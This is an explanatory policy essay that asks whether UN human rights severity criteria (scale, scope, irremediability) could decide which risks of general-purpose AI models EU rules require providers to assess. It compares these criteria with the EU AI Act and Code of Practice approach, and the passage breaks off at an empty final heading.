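# Using human rights severity criteria to decide which risks of general-purpose AI models must be assessed

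## The question and the two traditions behind it

European Union law requires developers of the most advanced AI models to assess the harm those models could do. The rules name some harms that every developer must examine and leave each developer to select the others. For example, a company that has signed the EU's code of practice must examine whether its model could help someone make or release a biological weapon, whatever the company thinks of the danger. It must examine in depth whether the model discriminates by sex or ethnic origin only if its own screening identifies discrimination as a "systemic risk".

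These rules are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (the Code), one part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. Independent experts led the drafting. Signing is voluntary, and the Code is one way for a company to show that it complies with the EU AI Act, the Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Under the Act, a company that develops a model and places it on the market is a "provider".

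A mandatory category is a type of risk that a provider must assess whatever its own view of the risk. The Code has four, called specified systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. A discretionary category is a type of risk that a provider assesses in depth only if its own screening selects it. In this screening, the provider must list the risks its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, drawing on a set of examples that includes non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression and public mental health. It then considers the nature and sources of each risk and decides which ones are systemic. A provider that follows the Code must therefore consider discrimination, but it can do so briefly and set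 it aside.

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a standard of conduct for companies, rank harms differently, by how grave they are for the people affected, how many people they affect and whether they can be remedied. A regulator could in principle use that ranking to decide which risks providers must assess. Whether this would work depends on the ranking's purpose and on what the existing rules require of a model and its provider.

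### General-purpose models and the products built on them

A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform many kinds of task and that developers can build into many different products. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines it in roughly these terms, without a numerical threshold. Under a rule of thumb that the European Commission explains in its *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. There are exceptions both among models that meet these criteria and among models that don't.

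Most people cannot use a model on its own. Under *Recital 97* of the EU AI Act, it needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an "AI system", or in ordinary speech a product. The same model can underlie a chatbot, a programming assistant and a tool that sorts job applications, each run by a different company.

The distinction matters for harms to people's rights. When a woman loses a job because a sorting tool marks down women's CVs, the harm comes through a product, and EU law deals with much of the problem at the product level. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software as a high-risk use, and high-risk uses carry their own duties. An amending regulation, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed those duties until 2 December 2027. The same regulation allows model providers to process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions,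 where they need it to find and correct bias. It also states that this permission creates no obligation to look for bias.

There is still a case for looking at the model, because a bias in it can pass into every product that uses it, and the company selling the product may know little about how the provider trained the model. The border between models and systems is also unclear. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, a 2026 paper that draws on a review of 896 others, points out that the Act never defines "AI model" on its own, which leaves it unclear when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties. The European Commission's non-binding guidance is that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original.

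### What it means to assess a risk

Under the Code, a provider must complete a full assessment, at a minimum, before it places a model on the market. The provider begins by identifying the model's systemic risks, using the screening and the fixed list of four risks, and writing scenarios of how each could occur.

The provider then analyses each risk. It gathers information that does not depend on the model, for example from published research, incident records and interviews. It also runs model evaluations, which test what the model can do and what it tends to do, and traces the pathways by which the model could lead to harm. It uses this evidence to estimate how probable the harm is and how severe it would be. Monitoring continues after release, and the provider may reopen the assessment because of what it finds.

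Last, the provider decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria set out and justified in a written framework, with a safety margin for error. For the four specified risks, the criteria must be measurable tiers of model capability, at least one of which the model has not yet reached. For a risk that the provider has selected itself, it can use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. If a risk is unacceptable, the provider adds safeguards and repeats the process.

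### What depends on the category

Nearly all of these duties apply to each systemic risk the provider has *identified*. If a provider selects discrimination during screening, it must treat it much as it would biological weapons, but if it screens discrimination out, the later duties don't apply to that risk.

Once a risk is identified, the Code requires the provider to test the model for it before release. The evaluations must be at least state of the art and run by teams with expertise in the subject, and the Code gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most of them. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model for that risk, unless the model is similarly safe to or safer than one that has already passed, or the provider has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

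The category also determines what the regulator sees. Providers report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, normally by the time a model goes on the market. For an identified risk, the report contains the relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, any available reports by outside evaluators, and the provider's reasons for finding the risk acceptable. For a risk that the provider screened out, the AI Office can expect little more than a description of the screening process, so it would have few test results with which to dispute the provider's judgement.

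An identified risk can also stop a release. A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it has found the model's systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. An unassessed risk cannot stop a release, however serious it later proves to be.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can evaluate a model itself, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as the journalist Alina Maria Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. In *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, Stan (2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code had urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100. An office of that size will struggle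 to re-examine every provider's screening, which makes the fixed list more important. But each new mandatory category would also give the same few people more reports to read.

### Which risks count as systemic

The word "systemic" has a legal meaning here, and it limits what a provider's screening can select. In plain words, Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act describes a systemic risk as one that

- is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models;
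- has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so widely or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole; and
- can spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products that contain it and the people who use them.

The definition includes fundamental rights, so discrimination is not excluded by its subject matter. But discrimination is hard to link to high-impact capabilities, because much weaker models can discriminate too.

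The European Commission's own explanations list harms to rights alongside other major risks. Its question-and-answer document, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), gives harmful discrimination at scale as an example of systemic risk, alongside help with biological weapons. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), when the Commission announced the start of enforcement, it included "threats to fundamental rights" among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address, together with cybersecurity, manipulation and loss of control. The Code makes the last three specified risks, but it lists threats to fundamental rights only as one of the types of risk for the provider to screen. It also mentions fundamental rights in its lists of sources of systemic risk, its rules on reporting serious incidents and its description of harmful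 manipulation, but none of these passages makes them a separate mandatory category.

A separate test determines which models fall under these duties. Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the Commission's rule of thumb for a general-purpose model. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that they will reach it. In the notification, they can contest the presumption by arguing that their model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Training compute is a proxy for capability, and the chairs of the Code doubted that it would work for long. They had drafted the Code assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the systemic risk duties, but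 they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years.

Neither the definition nor the presumption had changed by September 2026, and the EU AI Act still contained the 10^25 compute threshold. The European Union's Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, amended Article 3 only by rewording the term "safety component" and defining two classes of smaller company. It did not change Articles 51 to 55, the core rules on models with systemic risk. The Commission can still change the compute threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect only after the European Parliament and the Council have had three months to object, unless both agree sooner.

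### Safety regulation

Safety regulation starts from a hazard, meaning an event or capability that can hurt people, and is based on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The EU AI Act defines risk this way, as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Providers under the Code estimate both, and may express them on a grid, such as "unlikely" by "high" impact, or as a percentage range and a range of damage in euros. The Code's rules on who inside a company is responsible for risk also reflect best practice in other safety-critical industries, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). This approach suits dangers that engineers can test for before anyone is harmed, such as help with biological weapons. It is weaker at showing who suffers, because the same probability and the same sum in euros can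 describe a small loss to each of a million people or the ruin of a few hundred.

### Business and human rights

The other tradition starts from people's rights and how a company's activities affect them. It took its present form under John Ruggie, the UN Secretary-General's Special Representative on human rights and business from 2005 to 2011. In 2008 Ruggie proposed a framework to the UN Human Rights Council, which welcomed it unanimously. His final report, *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (Ruggie, 2011), describes the framework's three pillars: states have a duty to protect people against abuses by others, including companies; companies have a responsibility to respect human rights; and people who have suffered harm need better access to a remedy. The report also set out principles for putting the framework into practice, and the Council unanimously endorsed them on 16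 June 2011.

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) are not a treaty and expressly create no new obligations in international law. They set respect for human rights as a standard of conduct expected of every company, whatever its size, in addition to compliance with national law. This standard is distinct from legal liability, so a provider does not break the law merely by ignoring the principles, though a state may write parts of them into its legislation.

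The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* call for companies to carry out human rights due diligence. Principle 17 sets out four steps: assess actual and potential harms to people's rights, act on the findings, track how well the response works, and communicate what the company has done. The process covers harms that a company causes or contributes to, as well as harms directly linked to its products through a business relationship. On this view, a model provider could not disregard the sorting tool that a customer built on its model.

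The assessment step differs most from the Code's. The United Nations commentary asks companies to work out who may be affected, to consult those people directly where possible, and to pay special attention to groups at heightened risk of vulnerability or marginalisation. Companies should repeat the assessment at intervals, including before a product launch. "Risk" here means risk to people, so a danger only to the company's finances or reputation does not count. Companies should consider all internationally recognised human rights, since they can affect almost any of them.

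Under the Guiding Principles, a company should address every harm to people's rights with which it is involved. If it cannot address them all at once, it should begin with the most severe. The Principles contain no fixed list of mandatory harms, and they do not allow a company to leave out a class of harm because that harm has no link to advanced technology.

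## Severity, its three factors and likelihood

If a company must start with the most severe harms, it needs a way to judge severity. Ruggie defines severity in one sentence of the commentary to Principle 14, by "scale, scope and irremediable character". He applies these criteria to "adverse impacts", meaning actions that remove or reduce someone's ability to enjoy their human rights.

The fullest explanation is in the United Nations' *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), an interpretive guide that the UN human rights office prepared with Ruggie. It does not change the Principles or add to them. It explains the three words as follows:

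- Scale is how grave the harm is.
- Scope is how many people the harm affects or will affect.
- Irremediability is any limit on restoring those people to a situation at least the same as, or equivalent to, the one they were in before.

Severity consists of scale, scope and irremediability. People often list "severity, scope and irremediability" instead, using "severity" when they mean scale. This is an easy mistake because in everyday English "severe" means grave and "scale" suggests large numbers. The EU AI Act uses "scale" in this everyday sense when it describes a systemic risk as one that can spread "at scale".

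What a company means by "severity" can change the result of its assessment. Suppose it adopts the rule that severity outweighs likelihood. If it takes severity to mean gravity alone, the rule does not cover harms that are severe because they are widespread or permanent. If it takes severity to mean all three factors and also scores scope separately, it counts the number of victims twice. A European Parliament draft of the AI Act, reproduced by Digital Policy Alert, came close to this double counting. It defined a "significant risk" by its severity, intensity, probability and duration, and by its ability to affect one person, several people or a particular group. It is unclear what "severity" adds to a list that already includes intensity, duration and reach. Article 3 of the adopted Act does not include this definition.

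### Scale

A death is clearly more severe than an insult. If a woman follows a chatbot's wrong advice about a dose of medicine and dies, she loses her right to life and every other right with it. If the chatbot instead calls her stupid, she may be upset for an afternoon, but she can still do everything she could before.

To judge scale, a company has to ask how much of a right people lose in the circumstances. The United Nations guide rules out ranking the rights themselves, such as placing life above privacy, because international human rights law has no hierarchy of rights. The answer is sometimes obvious, and the guide's examples are harm to life and health and harm that fundamentally affects the welfare of whole groups or communities.

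Companies should also always give priority to "gross" abuses. International law has no uniform definition of these, but the United Nations would generally include genocide, slavery, torture, enforced disappearance, arbitrary and prolonged detention, and systematic discrimination. Systematic discrimination matters here because the Code leaves discrimination to each provider's screening. But a biased model does not automatically amount to systematic discrimination, and the guide gives no threshold for when it would.

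Scale is harder to judge when the company and the people harmed disagree about it. The United Nations gives the example of damage to land that an indigenous community owns but does not farm. The company may see a minor loss of property that it can compensate for with money or another plot, while the community may see a far greater loss because of the land's place in its culture and beliefs. A slur in a model's output can be hard to judge for the same reason. An engineer may see it as merely rude, while a member of a persecuted minority may see it as a sign of worse to come. The guide recommends talking to the people whose rights are at risk, which is difficult for a provider that does not yet know who will use its model, or in which products.

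### Scope

Scope is the number of people a harm affects, so a leak of one patient's medical record has a smaller scope than a leak of a million records. The number includes people the harm will affect later, such as those who become ill years after exposure to pollution. The UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework, a guide to company reporting, also includes people the harm *could* affect.

For a general-purpose model, it is more useful to count the people who would suffer if the harm happened. The wider count, which includes everyone who might conceivably come to harm, gives almost every risk of a popular model an enormous scope, so scope no longer helps distinguish between risks. If a model reveals a private conversation, for example, the narrower count includes the people in the conversation and anyone mentioned in it, but not the model's other users.

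Both UN definitions of scope count the individuals affected, rather than the share of a group. Suppose one faulty translation tool cuts off 900 of the 1,000 speakers of a small language from a public service, and another cuts off 9,000 people out of nine million. Under both definitions, the second failure has ten times the scope of the first, though it affects 0.1% of its group and the first affects 90%. The *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible Business Conduct* (2018) from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, leaves slightly more room to consider the share. It defines scope as the "reach" of the harm and gives the number of individuals as only one example of how to measure it.

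The share of people affected can still matter, but it fits better under scale. When a harm reaches nearly everyone in a community, each member also loses the neighbours and institutions they would have turned to for help, which makes the harm graver. The United Nations' example of harm to the welfare of entire communities supports this reading, as do the OECD's sample indicators for environmental harm, which list the percentage of available water a company uses under scale and the geographic reach of the damage under scope. On this reading, the second translation failure has the larger scope and the first has the greater scale, and a company would need to report both figures.

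### Irremediability

The third factor is how far the person harmed can be restored to their earlier situation. Under the United Nations definition, financial compensation is relevant only as far as it can do that, and no payment to a family can restore a person who has died. If a fraudster uses a cloned voice to steal €500 and the bank repays it the next day, the victim is nearly back where she started. If the fraud took the savings she needed for an operation and the money comes back two years later, she may still be much worse off.

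Correcting an error or deleting content can stop a harm from growing, which is worth doing, but it often doesn't undo the harm already done. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells an employer that a job applicant has a conviction for theft. The provider can correct the answer for the next employer, but the first has already hired someone else. Similarly, a service can delete a fake sexual image of a schoolgirl from its own servers, but it can't delete the copies on her classmates' phones or make them forget what they saw.

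A harm can therefore be irremediable even though the victim receives a remedy. Under the Guiding Principles, as published by the non-profit Shift, remedies may include apologies, restitution, rehabilitation, compensation, fines and guarantees that the harm will not happen again. Several of these do not restore what the victim lost. A company that apologises, pays a fine and changes its practices may have done everything it owed, yet the victim may still be worse off for life.

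Delay can also make a harm less remediable. In a United Nations example, a company unfairly dismisses workers and is slow to respond. The workers may have to move away to find other jobs, which makes it harder to reinstate them. For a model provider, irremediability therefore depends partly on how soon it learns of a problem, and it may learn late when the harm comes through another company's product.

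Irremediability is also a matter of degree. The UN guide's definition covers "any limits" on restoration, and the UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework refers to how easily people could return to their earlier enjoyment of a right. On a literal reading, almost every harm is partly irremediable, since even the time a person spends disputing a bill cannot be restored. A regulator that wanted to use this factor as a yes-or-no test would have to decide how much lasting loss is enough, because the definitions set no threshold.

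### Whether one factor is enough

According to the United Nations, an impact can be "reasonably considered 'severe'" even with just one of the three characteristics. If a court jails an innocent man because of an AI tool's false match, the harm is severe even though its scope is one person.

Under the guide, a single factor can be enough to make a harm severe, but the company judges when it is. Wide reach alone is not always enough. For example, a spelling mistake in a chatbot's answer would not be a severe harm to human rights even if ten million people saw it.

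The factors also tend to be correlated. The United Nations observes that harms of greater scale or scope are often less remediable. The gravest injuries are usually permanent, and a company that has harmed a million people must find them all before it can remedy the harm. But there are many exceptions. If a company overcharges five million customers by €2 each, the harm is widespread but minor, and automatic refunds can reverse it. A model that reveals the address of one protected witness may harm only that person, but the harm is grave and perhaps permanent.

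Any company that scores each factor and averages the scores will have trouble with these mixed cases. The witness's case would score very low on scope, which would pull down the average. That is hard to reconcile with the rule that one factor can be enough to make a harm severe. Using the highest of the three scores would fit the rule better, but it would also label many more harms as severe.

### Where likelihood comes in

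Likelihood is an estimate, separate from severity, of how probable a harm is, and a company needs it only for harms that have not happened yet. The United Nations guide makes severity the predominant factor for human rights risks, whereas ordinary risk management treats likelihood as a primary factor too. Under the guide, likelihood may help to set the order of work in some circumstances, but low likelihood alone cannot justify giving less priority to preventing a severe harm. Before a company delays such work, it must consider whether it could remedy the harm afterwards.

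That condition suggests why the rule exists. A company that puts off dealing with a harm can still restore the victims if the harm is remediable, but not if it is irremediable, and the people who suffer are usually not the people who took the risk. The United Nations also says that a company may not simply weigh the cost of preventing a harm against the cost of being held to account for it. Nor may a company offset an injury to some people's rights by benefiting the rights of others, as it might offset carbon emissions.

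Another argument for the rule, not in the guide, is that the company usually estimates the probability itself. It has little history to go on for a new kind of model, and a low estimate saves it money.

The EU AI Act takes the ordinary approach of defining risk as a combination of probability and severity (Article 3(2)). This fits a law that the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, describes as product safety legislation at heart. Article 3 does not define severity or prescribe how to combine it with probability, though multiplying the two is common.

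| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths if it happens | 500 | 1 |
| Probability in a given year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.05 | 0.5 |

B is ten times as large a risk as A when probability is multiplied by the number of deaths, but A ranks first by severity. Every death is equally grave and irreversible, but A has 500 times the scope. Its low probability does not lower its rank.

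If the provider could eliminate only one of these risks, eliminating B would save more lives on average, which is a good argument for multiplication. Someone who prefers the UN approach could reply that B is also severe, so the provider should deal with both, and the ranking affects only which comes first. They could add that the estimate for A is much less certain than the estimate for B. If A's true probability were 1 in 500, A would be twice as large a risk as B even by multiplication. These replies are reasonable for two risks, but less convincing for a provider with fifty severe risks and a limited budget, which needs some further way to choose.

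The UN rule also sets no minimum probability, since the United Nations defines a potential impact as one that "may occur". Taken literally, the rule would rank any imaginable catastrophe above a death that is quite likely to happen next month. In practice a company has to apply some test of plausibility first, and the test it chooses will partly serve the same purpose as probability does under the AI Act.

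More recent guidance gives likelihood a larger role. In 2018 the OECD treated the significance of a harm as depending on both its likelihood and its severity, and told companies to set priorities by both. It kept the two criteria in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), which suggests, as a practical example, that companies set thresholds for low, medium and high severity and likelihood. BSR, which carries out human rights assessments for technology companies, also adds likelihood in its guide to generative AI, *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Impact Assessment* (2025). In its summary of the Guiding Principles, companies should first address the harms that are "most severe and likely", although Principle 24, which covers priorities, does not mention likelihood. A regulator adopting "the UN criteria" would therefore need to specify which version it meant.

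### Salience and financial materiality

A salient risk is one whose potential harm to people is among the most severe connected with a company's activities. An equally severe harm can therefore be salient for one company but not for another, depending on the other harms connected with each. The United Nations suggests that a communications technology company may pose a particular risk to privacy and access to information, and a chemical company to safe water. A company should concentrate on its salient risks, but it must not ignore the rest.

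Salience differs from financial materiality, though the two are easy to confuse. A fact is financially material if it matters to a company's economic performance, and so to its investors. Shift's *What are salient human rights issues?* explains that what is material depends on whom the company is informing or what its goal is, so it changes if the audience is shareholders alone. Salience is always measured by harm to people, whatever the audience.

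A model provider could face two problems in the same month: a software supplier sues it for €2 billion over an unpaid contract, and its model reveals where forty political exiles are living. The lawsuit is plainly material but not salient, since it may involve no harm to anyone's human rights. The exiles have little money and no lawyers, and the leak may never affect the company's accounts, but it is salient because some of them could be killed.

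Risks to people and risks to the business often overlap. Shift sees "strong convergence" between them where the risks to people are greatest, and Ruggie notes that harms to human rights can sometimes be material to a company's performance. The overlap is probably weakest when the victims are few, poor or unable to complain, as the exiles are. Shift also finds that many companies discount human rights when they assess materiality. Ruggie therefore says companies may fold human rights due diligence into their existing risk management only if the process goes beyond material risks to the company and includes risks to the people whose rights are at stake.

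### Vulnerable groups

The same event can be more severe for some people than for others. The United Nations describes vulnerable people as those who face a particular risk of discrimination and other harm to their rights. Depending on the context, they may include children, women, indigenous peoples, minorities and people with disabilities. Women are more vulnerable than men in some settings but not others, and a woman from a marginalised group may be vulnerable both as a woman and as a member of that group.

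BSR considers four sources of vulnerability: laws and policies that favour one group over another, social customs that do the same, life circumstances such as poverty or disability, and the need to stay hidden. A company that relies on complaints to find out about harm needs to take particular care with hidden groups, because people who are hiding may not complain even when they are harmed.

Vulnerability affects severity through the three existing factors, mostly scale, rather than as a fourth factor. If a model infers from a man's messages that he is gay and reveals it, he may be embarrassed in one country and go to prison in another. Vulnerability can also affect irremediability. According to the Principles' commentary on access to remedy, which Shift reproduces, vulnerable people often face extra cultural, social, physical and financial obstacles to using complaint procedures and courts.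 A harm that a wealthy person could have put right may be permanent for someone who can't afford to try. Many vulnerable groups are small, so harms to them often rate lower on scope. A company that looked mainly at the number of people affected would tend to overlook these groups, which is one reason to keep the three factors separate.

This makes severity hard to judge for a model, which has no single context. BSR points out that the training data for generative AI is often centred on Western countries and that performance varies between languages, so the severity of a harm can vary from place to place. It can also be especially high where someone uses the tool in healthcare or criminal justice. A provider that assigns one severity rating to a risk has to decide whose situation the rating describes. An average over all users would hide how severe the harm is for the people worst affected.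 The United Nations advises companies to focus on the people who may face the most severe harms, since a delayed response may hurt them disproportionately.

### Harms that build up

BSR uses the term "cumulative impacts" for harms that are minor individually but serious when they add up. They can come from one company over time or from several companies at once. BSR illustrates this with an image generator that reproduces a harmful stereotype about women. The harm from a single picture is likely to be minor. But if the tool reproduces the stereotype consistently, many more people see such pictures repeatedly, and BSR suggests that this could contribute to a rise in violence against women. It gives no evidence that this has happened.

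One example in the United Nations guide has the same structure. The guide lists companies that market sugary food and drink to children among those accused of contributing to harm, because of the effect on child obesity, although no single advertisement makes a child obese. It warns more generally that a harm which is not severe at first may develop into a more serious abuse if the company does not deal with it.

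Harm can also come from a combination of tools. In another BSR example, a user asks a chatbot for several pieces of code, each harmless alone, and assembles them elsewhere into a malicious program. The OECD similarly warns that two AI systems may be benign in isolation but more capable of causing harm when they interact without limits. A provider that tests only its own model, one answer at a time, could miss both problems.

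How severe a company judges a risk to be depends on what it chooses to rate. It will find little harm to anyone in a single stereotyped picture, but if it rates everything the model produces in a year, the scope is very large. Irremediability may also be high, because a company can't easily trace or reverse a gradual change in how people think. Rating the year's output fits a general-purpose model better, since a provider releases the whole model.

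The choice of unit changes likelihood too. If one answer in a million reveals someone's private data, the chance of harm from any particular answer is tiny. But if the model gives 100 million answers a day, it will reveal private data about 100 times a day, so harm is close to certain. The provider still has to judge how grave each leak is, how many people the leaks affect over the model's lifetime, and whether those people can get their privacy back.

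## Whether a way of ordering action can decide what is assessed

In the Guiding Principles, severity mainly settles which harms a company should deal with first. A regulator writing a list of mandatory categories would use severity at an earlier stage, to decide which risks a provider must examine in depth. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. A provider cannot assess every risk in equal depth.
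2. Severity is the right basis for choosing which risks to assess in depth.
3. A regulator can judge how severe a category of risk is before it knows how people will use a particular model.
4. A regulator can turn a ranking by severity into a cut-off, with mandatory categories above it and discretionary ones below.

The text of the Principles gives good support to the claim about depth and much less to the idea of a cut-off.

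### Whether a provider can assess everything

Principle 12 extends a company's responsibility to every internationally recognised human right. According to the United Nations guide, nobody can limit this responsibility to a subset of rights for a particular sector. A company that obstructs evidence, for example, harms the right to a fair trial, even though that right is directed at states. Principle 18, on assessment, also uses all recognised rights as its reference point. GANHRI (2023), the global alliance of national human rights institutions, urged the EU to take the same approach in its corporate due diligence directive, then under negotiation.

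Companies do not have to assess every right in equal depth. The guide's annex lists more than 30 articles of the two main human rights treaties. A small team could probably go through them for one model and ask how it might harm each right, but it could not run state-of-the-art tests for each. Under the United Nations commentary to Principle 12, a company can give some rights "heightened attention" in its industry as long as it reviews all of them periodically. A mandatory list is compatible with this only if it is a minimum and providers must still consider what is not on it.

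The commentary to Principle 17 goes further. It says that companies with so many entities in their value chains that due diligence on all of them would be "unreasonably difficult" should identify the general areas where the risk to human rights is most significant and prioritize those for due diligence. This is the best support in the text for choosing what to assess, because assessment is part of due diligence. It also suits general-purpose models, since a provider with thousands of business customers is in much the same position as a clothing company with thousands of suppliers.

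However, the "areas" in Principle 17 are things like suppliers' or clients' operating contexts, operations and products, not types of harm. Teixeira de Freitas (2024), in *Prioritisation under Value Chain Due Diligence*, points out that a company which narrows its search in this way must still look for the high-risk areas for every interest that due diligence protects. It could not assess human rights in depth and skip the environment. By the same reasoning, a provider could begin with recruitment and policing and leave video games until later, but it could not examine physical safety and ignore privacy. Principle 17 therefore gives more support to a list of uses that must be assessed than to a list of harms, which needs some further justification.

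### Whether severity should decide

Principle 24 is about prioritising "actions to address" harms. The legal scholar Larry Catá Backer (2025), in a draft of *The UNGP: A Commentary*, reads those words strictly and concludes that the prioritisation "extends no farther". Teixeira de Freitas also separates deciding what to assess from deciding what to address. A company makes the first decision by looking at risk factors such as sector, country and product, mostly from published sources, and the second by comparing harms it has already measured.

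Severity is one of the things an assessment is supposed to find out, so people who use it to choose what to assess usually start with a rough estimate. Shift's *Identification and Prioritization* (2026) explains how the EU's due diligence directive does this. Under Article 8, a company first carries out a "scoping exercise", using only reasonably available information, to find the general areas where harm is most likely and most severe. It then assesses those areas in depth.

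This solves the logical problem but leaves a practical one. An in-depth assessment will show when a rough estimate was too high, but a risk whose estimate is too low won't get that assessment, so the mistake may go unnoticed until someone is hurt. A regulator using rough estimates to write a list should therefore err on the high side.

The UN texts also support linking the depth of due diligence to severity. Under Principle 17, due diligence varies in complexity with the risk of severe harm, the company's size, and the nature and context of its operations. The UN guide calls severity the most important factor in determining which processes a company needs. In criticising the first draft of the directive, Shift (2022) argued that a decade of practice had shown that setting priorities by severity makes due diligence manageable. Shift exists to promote this approach, so it is not neutral, but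 it has worked with many of the companies concerned.

Likelihood still has a role in choosing what to assess, but it differs from its role in choosing what to fix. Shift explains that likelihood at the scoping stage means the chance that a kind of harm is connected with the company, and only later means the chance that the harm will happen. Child labour on cocoa farms is severe, but it has no obvious connection with language models, so it does not belong on a list for their providers. A model-assisted poisoning is connected with them, even if it is improbable.

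Shift cites the Fukushima nuclear disaster and the BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico to defend giving priority to severe but unlikely harms. Official reviews found that the companies had prepared too little because they thought such events too unlikely. These examples show that a low estimate of likelihood can be disastrously wrong, but not how often such estimates are wrong, because there are no official reviews of the cases where no disaster followed.

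According to Shift, the directive's recitals exclude four considerations from decisions about priority: how close the harm is to the company's operations, how much control the company has over it, how the company is involved, and whether the harm is also a legal or other risk to the business. The first two exclusions matter most for a model provider, which is often far from the harm and has little control over a customer's product. *Final Call for Alignment of the CS3D with the UNGPs*, a submission by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), warned EU lawmakers against loopholes for severe harms that occur when other people use a company's products. The final directive mostly leaves out what users do with a product. Its two-step method is a useful model for AI regulation, but its coverage is too narrow.

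Severity does not indicate how much an assessment would reveal. If a provider already knows that its model produces sexual images of real people, another month of measurement may be less useful than a month spent on prevention. If a harm arises only in a customer's product, tests on the model alone may find nothing and give false reassurance. Severity is a good reason to put a risk on the list, but a regulator must separately ask what kind of assessment would be informative.

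### Judging a category in advance

Under Principle 18, companies should look for "specific impacts on specific people" in a specific context. A regulator's category does not identify specific people. "Privacy", for example, covers both a model that reveals a man's shoe size and one that reveals where a woman is hiding from her violent husband. Backer argues that severity can be understood and valued only in context. Shift advises companies not to use broad labels such as "privacy" or "forced labour" once they reach the in-depth stage, because these labels do not show what is happening, where or why.

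However, under the commentary to the same Principle, companies should assess harms before a new activity or product launch and predict how the activity could affect people. A company that waited for full knowledge of the context would always assess the harms too late.

Some categories are also much easier to judge in advance than others. Mass poisoning is grave wherever it happens, but a wrong answer about tenants' rights may leave one person unharmed and cause another to lose her home. The premise therefore holds for categories whose harms are all about equally grave, and fails for categories whose harms range from trivial to terrible. As a result, a severity-based list will tend to include attacks and disasters and omit discrimination and loss of privacy, partly because the latter are harder to rate as a class, even though their worst cases can be severe.

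A regulator can reduce the bias by defining categories more narrowly. "Revealing the identity or whereabouts of people in hiding" is much easier to rate than "privacy", and "unequal treatment in access to jobs, housing or credit" is easier than "discrimination". But narrower categories make the list longer and leave gaps between entries, so an unexpected harm may not fit any of them.

The regulator could instead rate each broad category by its worst credible case, but nearly every right has a terrible worst case. For example, suppressing a doctor's posts interferes with free expression and could also hide the start of an epidemic. If the regulator accepts every such scenario, no category will fall below the severity threshold. Accepting only the credible ones would require it to consider likelihood again.

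### From a ranking to a line

The commentary to Principle 24, reproduced in globalNAPs' *Guiding Principle 24*, describes severity as "not an absolute concept in this context" but relative to the other harms the company has identified. Relative severity is enough to decide which harms to address first, but it is a problem when setting a cut-off for which risks must be assessed.

Suppose discrimination is the second most severe risk of a fairly weak model. The provider then releases a stronger model that can also help people make nerve agents, attack hospital computers and sabotage dams. Discrimination drops to fifth place, though nothing has improved for the people it harms. If the rule were "assess your four most severe risks", the provider could stop assessing discrimination because its model had become more dangerous. The same rule would require a provider with only trivial risks to assess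 four of them.

A defender of severity-based categories can reply that the relative ranking is only a default, since the commentary applies it "in the absence of specific legal guidance" and a regulator can supply that guidance. Backer takes the phrase as a reminder that states may direct how companies set priorities. The commentary to Principle 3, in Shift's *UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, also encourages states to consider a "smart mix" of mandatory and voluntary measures. This reply convincingly answers the objection that the Principles forbid a fixed line.

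The words "in this context" also support the defender's case, because severity is not purely relative elsewhere in the Principles. Under Principle 21, companies whose operations pose risks of severe harm should report formally. If "severe" meant only "worse than the company's other harms", every company with at least two unequal harms would have to report. The UN guide's rule that gross abuses always come first does not depend on a company's other harms either. A regulator can therefore use an absolute notion of severity without departing from the Principles.

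The regulator still has to set a threshold, since the Principles don't provide one. It will have to consider how many full assessments providers can carry out well, how many reports its own staff can read, and how much serious harm the public will accept without a prior check. These choices are partly political, and the regulator should say so, because calling the result "the UN threshold" would be misleading.

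A fixed cut-off might also mean that a risk just below it is never addressed, whereas a queue eventually reaches every harm.

Once a company has addressed its most severe and likely harms within a reasonable time, Article 9 of the EU directive requires it to address the others. In return, the company faces no penalty merely for leaving a less significant harm unaddressed. Shift notes that a company loses this protection if it sets its priorities by anything other than severity and likelihood. AI rules could similarly let a provider postpone work on the risks below the cutoff without penalty, but only for a limited time and only if it had ranked the risks honestly.

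### The objection that rights are indivisible

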